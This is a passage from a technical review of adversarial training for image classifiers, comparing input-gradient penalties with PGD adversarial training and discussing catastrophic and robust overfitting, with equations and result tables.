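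dθ/dt = −∇_θE − (η/4)∇_θ‖∇_θE‖² − (η/2)(∂∇_θE/∂φ)∇_φF.

The second term is the correction for a single player. The third, the interaction term, appears because φ moves during the step and changes the gradient for θ.

If the players have opposite losses, F = −E, the interaction term is a gradient. The modified loss for θ is then

E + (η/4)‖∇_θE‖² − (η/4)‖∇_φE‖².

Finite steps penalise each player's own gradient but favour a larger gradient for the opponent, which can destabilise the game. For E = θφ, the original flow circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. With step size η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of 2.70 over 100 steps, and the modified flow predicts 2.72.

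Rosca and colleagues tested the theory on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. When the two networks had opposite losses on CIFAR-10, simultaneous updates gave worse images than alternating ones. Adding penalties that cancelled the interaction terms substantially improved simultaneous training. With another common generator loss, the two update schemes gave similar results.

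For general losses, the interaction term need not be the gradient of any penalty. For example, let θ have two coordinates, with E = θ₁φ and F = −θ₂φ. The interaction term moves θ₁ at speed ηθ₂/2 but does not move θ₂. No function has this gradient, because its mixed second derivatives would be unequal.

Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, avoid the problem by holding the opponent's gradient at its value from the start of the step. The interaction term then becomes the gradient of a penalty,

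(η/2) ∇_φE · ∇_φF(θₜ₋₁, φₜ₋₁),

where θₜ₋₁ and φₜ₋₁ are the parameters before the update. This penalty describes only one step, so each update has its own modified loss. Rosca and Deisenroth print a coefficient of η/2 for the player's own gradient penalty as well, but their flow implies η/4.

Neither paper applies the analysis to adversarial training, and no published two-player version appears to do so. Unlike the second player in these games, the usual attack restarts at each parameter update, often uses the sign of the gradient and projects the result, and may move the input too far for a small-step expansion. The expansion also requires small parameter steps, so it cannot describe training at the edge of stability.

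The closest existing result is the equation of Gu and colleagues, whose attack takes plain gradient steps. It agrees with the two-player formula for alternating updates, although the penalties in the two differ. If the attacker moves first and each player takes one step of size η, the two-player formula adds (η/4)‖v‖² to the modified loss for θ, where v is the input gradient. Gu and colleagues' penalty for one attack step on one example is twice as large, (η/2)‖v‖², because their equation follows only the parameters. In the two-player flow, the perturbation also moves, and its movement accounts for the other half of the effect.

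## Do deep networks behave as if their input gradients were penalised?

For a small perturbation radius epsilon, adversarial training should act like ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient. Researchers have tested this on deep networks in two ways. Some train a network on clean images with the penalty alone and compare its robustness with that of an adversarially trained network. This shows whether the penalty is enough to produce robustness, but not whether adversarial training produces it the same way. Others measure the input gradients of adversarially trained networks. This is weaker evidence, because a network that resists small perturbations will usually have small input gradients however it was trained. Neither approach tests the gradient-flow description of training, since both examine finished networks rather than the paths that training took.

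### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

The best result for the penalty comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, in which Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They minimised the average of

0.8 · L + 1.2 · ε‖v‖₁,

where L is the cross-entropy loss at the clean image, v is the input gradient and ε = 4/255. The first-order formula for l-infinity attacks gives the two terms equal weight, so relative to the loss their penalty was 1.5 times as strong as predicted. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The accuracies were:

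| Training | Clean images | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (3-step PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and each batch took 63% as long. (Some of the paper's other tables give 56.16% for adversarial training.) The gap in robust accuracy grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected if the penalty captures only the first-order part of the robust loss. However, adversarial training used a radius of 4/255 throughout, and it might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255 with a smaller radius. Strengthening the penalty did not close the gap. The best weights, 0.6 and 1.4, gave 52.48% accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

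A network with small input gradients can look more robust than it is. If the loss is flat at an image but steep nearby, gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist, which is called gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found little sign of it. Doubling the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack raised its success rate by only 0.02 points. PGD applied directly to the penalised network reduced its accuracy to 54%, while perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network reduced it only to 63.59%. If the penalised network's gradients had been masked, the transferred attack would probably have been stronger.

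Both figures are still above average for ImageNet. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and found a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 46.69% at this radius, with a range of roughly 26% to 64%. A larger adversarially trained Swin Transformer reaches 59.56%. Robust models also had 8.5 points lower clean accuracy, on average, than standard models of the same architecture, so the loss of six to seven points here is typical. Researchers who need robust ImageNet classifiers still usually choose adversarially trained models, as in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have improved on 51.58% with a gradient penalty alone.

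Comparisons at a single radius can mislead. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing the radius moved each of ten ImageNet models by at least two places in the ranking. Here the order seems stable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran 100-step PGD at radii up to 32/255, and the penalised network stayed within ten points of the adversarially trained one.

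### Earlier penalties and the role of smooth activations

Gradient penalties had a mixed record before this. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used the squared penalty (λ/2)‖v‖∗², which corresponds to a soft limit on the perturbation. To avoid differentiating the network twice, they moved each image a distance of 0.01 in the attack direction and estimated the gradient norm from the change in loss. On CIFAR-10 this took 5.2 hours of training, compared with 12.1 hours for adversarial training with seven attack steps at 8/255. The error rates on 1,000 test images were:

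| Training | Clean images | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five points more robust than the gradient penalty. That figure compares the penalised network with one adversarially trained at ε = 2/255, under attacks of size 8/255. The network trained at ε = 8/255 was 12.7 points more robust than the penalised one, but it also made nearly twice as many errors on clean images.

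On ImageNet they used a squared l2 penalty, which increased training time from 20 to 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards. At radius 2/255, the penalty cut the share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses from 90% to 53%. At 8/255 the share was still 96%. They did not train an adversarial network on ImageNet for comparison.

To check for masked gradients, Finlay and Oberman attacked each image with PGD and three other methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. PGD usually found it, but another attack found a smaller one on a significant share of images, so PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. They also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee against l2 attacks. At an l2 radius of 0.25, the guarantee failed for 47% of images with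 the penalised network and 90% with the standard one.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the earlier difficulty to ReLU activations. They took a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and replaced its ReLU activations with one of two smooth alternatives, GeLU or SiLU. After training on ImageNet, the accuracies on clean images and under AutoAttack at 4/255 were:

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
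|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

A one-dimensional example shows why ReLU makes an input-gradient penalty hard to minimise by gradient descent. Let the loss be max(0, x − b), where b is trainable. The input gradient is 1 if x is above b and 0 if it is below. Raising b past x would remove the penalty, but the penalty's derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides, so the penalty has no effect on how gradient descent updates b. With a smooth activation, the input gradient changes gradually and the derivative is not zero. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it only needs the derivative of the loss at the perturbed input.

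The ReLU network failed on clean images too, so the main problem was optimisation rather than masked gradients. Even with smooth activations, the penalty needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very small initial learning rate. A failed run with a gradient penalty is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Training with the penalty can also succeed with ReLU, as it did for Finlay and Oberman. Their estimate of the gradient norm responds to units that switch on or off within the distance of 0.01, which may have helped, but that distance is short compared with the l2 length of 1.74 calculated earlier for attacks of radius 8/255.

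Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the penalty gave 39.60% and adversarial training gave 42.05%, but the adversarial training baseline was weak. For a similar network, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists 44.33% for multi-step adversarial training and 50.49% with a running average of the weights. That 6.16-point gain from averaging is larger than the 4.5-point gap between the penalty and adversarial training on ImageNet.

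### Input gradients of adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks do have much smaller input gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average l1 norm over 10,000 ImageNet images for publicly available models:

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 |
| Swin, base size | 3,892 | 37 |
| Swin, large | 2,408 | 34 |

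In the adversarially trained base-size Swin, the average input-gradient norm was 11 for images on which a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 for those on which it succeeded. Part of this difference may reflect confidence, since confident correct classifications have smaller gradients. Finlay and Oberman found a similar reduction from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a different loss. The average l2 norm was 3.05 after standard training, 0.40 after adversarial training and 0.35 with their stronger l2 penalty.

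At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks both have an average gradient l2 norm of 0.31. Their average curvatures, measured by the norm of the matrix of second derivatives, are 0.79 and 0.75, compared with about a million after standard training. Despite these nearly identical averages, the two robust networks differ by 4.5 points under attack.

The two networks differ away from the clean images. As the input moves towards its attacked version, the gradient and curvature rise faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalised network's loss also departs further from linearity within the perturbation radius, by 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ on average compared with 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. This fits the theory, because the penalty acts only at the training images, while adversarial training also lowers the loss at points around them.

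The networks also differ on misclassified images, though the averages do not show it. Most of these images have large input gradients in the adversarially trained network, whereas many have small ones in the penalised network. Adversarial training therefore does not reproduce the penalty's effect on individual images.

The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin network to align the gradients of its class outputs with the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradients. Its accuracy was 35.02% under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. Training may also have made the gradients smaller, so this result does not fully separate the effects of direction and size.

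### Catastrophic overfitting

The first-order penalty describes training with FGSM, the one-step sign attack, only while the loss is nearly linear between an image and its attacked version. Suppose the loss at a fraction s of the way to the attacked image is 0.2 + 8s(1 − s). The slope at the image is 8, so the first-order formula predicts that the attack raises the loss by 8. The loss actually rises by 2 halfway along and returns to 0.2 at the end of the step, so the FGSM attack does not raise it. A network can therefore withstand the training attack by making the loss curved rather than flat. PGD, which takes smaller steps, would find the high loss in between.

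This kind of bending accompanies catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during one-step training. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at radius 8/255 and saw accuracy under ten-step PGD drop from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat run with more frequent measurements, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% in 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack no longer pointed in a useful direction, since the cosine similarity between its perturbation and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero.

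Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured the bending more directly in *SORA*. After the collapse, a network trained at 8/255 was accurate under FGSM perturbations of size 6/255 but much less accurate at 2/255. To detect the problem early, they computed the cosine between the input gradients at the attack's starting point and at the attacked image. If the loss is linear, the cosine is 1. In the example above, the slopes are 8 and −8, so the cosine is −1. Measuring it adds almost no computation, because one-step training already computes nearly everything it needs. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan found an even longer warning period, in which the training attack and PGD drifted apart over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

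The loss of linearity therefore comes before the loss of robustness, as we would expect if it were the cause. Remedies that target the loss of linearity also support this explanation. Teymourian and colleagues shorten the attack step when the slope in the attack direction has fallen by the end of the step, and report that this consistently prevented the collapse across data sets and architectures. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies another early sign, training attacks that lower the loss instead of raising it, and reports that discouraging them eliminates the collapse. However, Pan's comparison lists a version of this method with an average of 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet and a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests that some runs still failed. A third approach, in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and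 Participation Ratio* (2025), adapts the norm of the attack during training. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, it reached 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

A direct gradient penalty also avoids the problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network on ImageNet with FGSM from random starting points, and it collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse. In the example above, the penalty depends on the slope of 8 at the image, so bending the loss farther from the image does not reduce the penalty.

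Pan explains why training does not restore the lost robustness. He kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and measured the loss on straight lines from the average to the current weights. On these lines the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value once the collapse had happened. Because the training loss changes so little, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back towards the average. The flow of the true robust loss would strongly resist movement in this direction, but FGSM training stops following that flow when its attack fails.

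Why the weights move away is less clear. Pan informally treats the movement as random drift caused by gradient noise. He also says that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the average, but this does not rule out that the collapse helped training, because averaged weights often have a lower loss than individual ones.

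Pan reset the weights to the average whenever validation accuracy under PGD dropped by more than eight points. He trained with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy, close to the 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights, and used about half the computation. Four runs are too few to establish reliability because, as Pan notes, the result is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

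### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which the robust loss on the training data keeps falling while robust error on test data rises. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), this begins shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate. The flow of the robust loss predicts the fall in training loss, but the improvement does not carry over to new images. Finlay and colleagues noted that a gradient penalty on the training images has the same limitation.

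*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) measures the effect on individual test images. Under adversarial training with PGD, 10.21% of them were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last, compared with 7.32% for TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. The network still learned the features it needed for clean images. The paper proposes that it lost robustness because it also memorised noise in the training data, which an attacker can exploit.

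Other explanations concern the amount of data or the features that networks learn. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes in a short survey that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than standard learning. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both kinds of overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share. After catastrophic overfitting, the network had almost completely lost them. This finding does not by itself explain why further training removes these features.

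Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, offer an explanation based on gradient flow. They consider very wide networks in the kernel regime. Their attack follows the input gradient for a fixed time, with no hard limit on the perturbation. With squared loss and a single output, such an attack multiplies the residual rᵢ of example i by a factor aᵢ > 1. If these factors stay constant during training, the clean residuals follow

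dr/dt = −ΘAr, so r(t) = exp(−ΘAt) r(0),

where A is the diagonal matrix of the factors aᵢ. The entries of Θ, the neural tangent kernel, are inner products between the parameter gradients of pairs of training examples. In standard training A is the identity matrix.

The change in the network's prediction at a new input x is then

f(x, t) − f(x, 0) = −Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ [r(0) − r(t)],

where Θ(x, X) contains the inner products between x and the training examples. Early on, the factors aᵢ affect which examples the network fits first. Eventually every residual goes to zero, A drops out, and the network computes the same function as after standard training. Fu and Wang conclude that long adversarial training gradually loses the robustness it gained at first, which would also explain why stopping early helps.

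This conclusion depends heavily on Fu and Wang's simplification of evaluating the parameter gradients at the clean inputs, so that the attack changes only the size of the residuals. This leaves out the shift of the inputs, which produces the ridge penalty in Sabelli's equations. Without that penalty, nothing shrinks the weights, so training should return to the standard solution. Fu and Wang prove that the simplification becomes exact when the input dimension goes to infinity along with the layer widths, but images have a fixed number of pixels. For linear models, the conclusion holds exactly when the attack radius is below Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold.

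In most of Fu and Wang's experiments with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose quickly and then declined slowly. They also built infinitely wide networks from their formula, but chose the values that replace At by training against attacks on 2,000 held-out images. For a five-layer fully connected network at radius 8/255, the resulting network reached 21.90% accuracy under attack, compared with 4.74% for the infinitely wide network without adversarial training and 21.05% for a finite adversarially trained one. Some values in the formula therefore produce robustness, but because Fu and Wang fitted them instead of calculating them from the training attack, the result does not show that real training produces these values.

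### Comparing the predicted and actual paths

No published study appears to compare the path predicted by a continuous-time equation for adversarial training with the measured path of a deep network. Fu and Wang's work comes closest, but their main experiments do not plot their formula's predicted accuracy over time against a real training run. Gu and colleagues checked their equation only on small models, and Sabelli's simulations used linear models.

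Evidence suggests that Fu and Wang's formula would miss part of the training path, because the formula uses a fixed tangent kernel and the kernel changes during training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) follows the kernel through complete training runs and divides training into a stage in which the kernel adapts to the data and a later one in which it stays nearly fixed. Fu and Wang also cite experiments in which adversarial training rapidly changed the kernel of a finite network into one that encodes robust features.

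A direct test would start an ordinary adversarial training run and a numerical solution of the flow from the same weights and compare them at equal times, as Cohen and colleagues did for standard training. The numerical solution would need very small parameter steps and a strong multi-step attack at each one, so it would take far more computation than the ordinary run.
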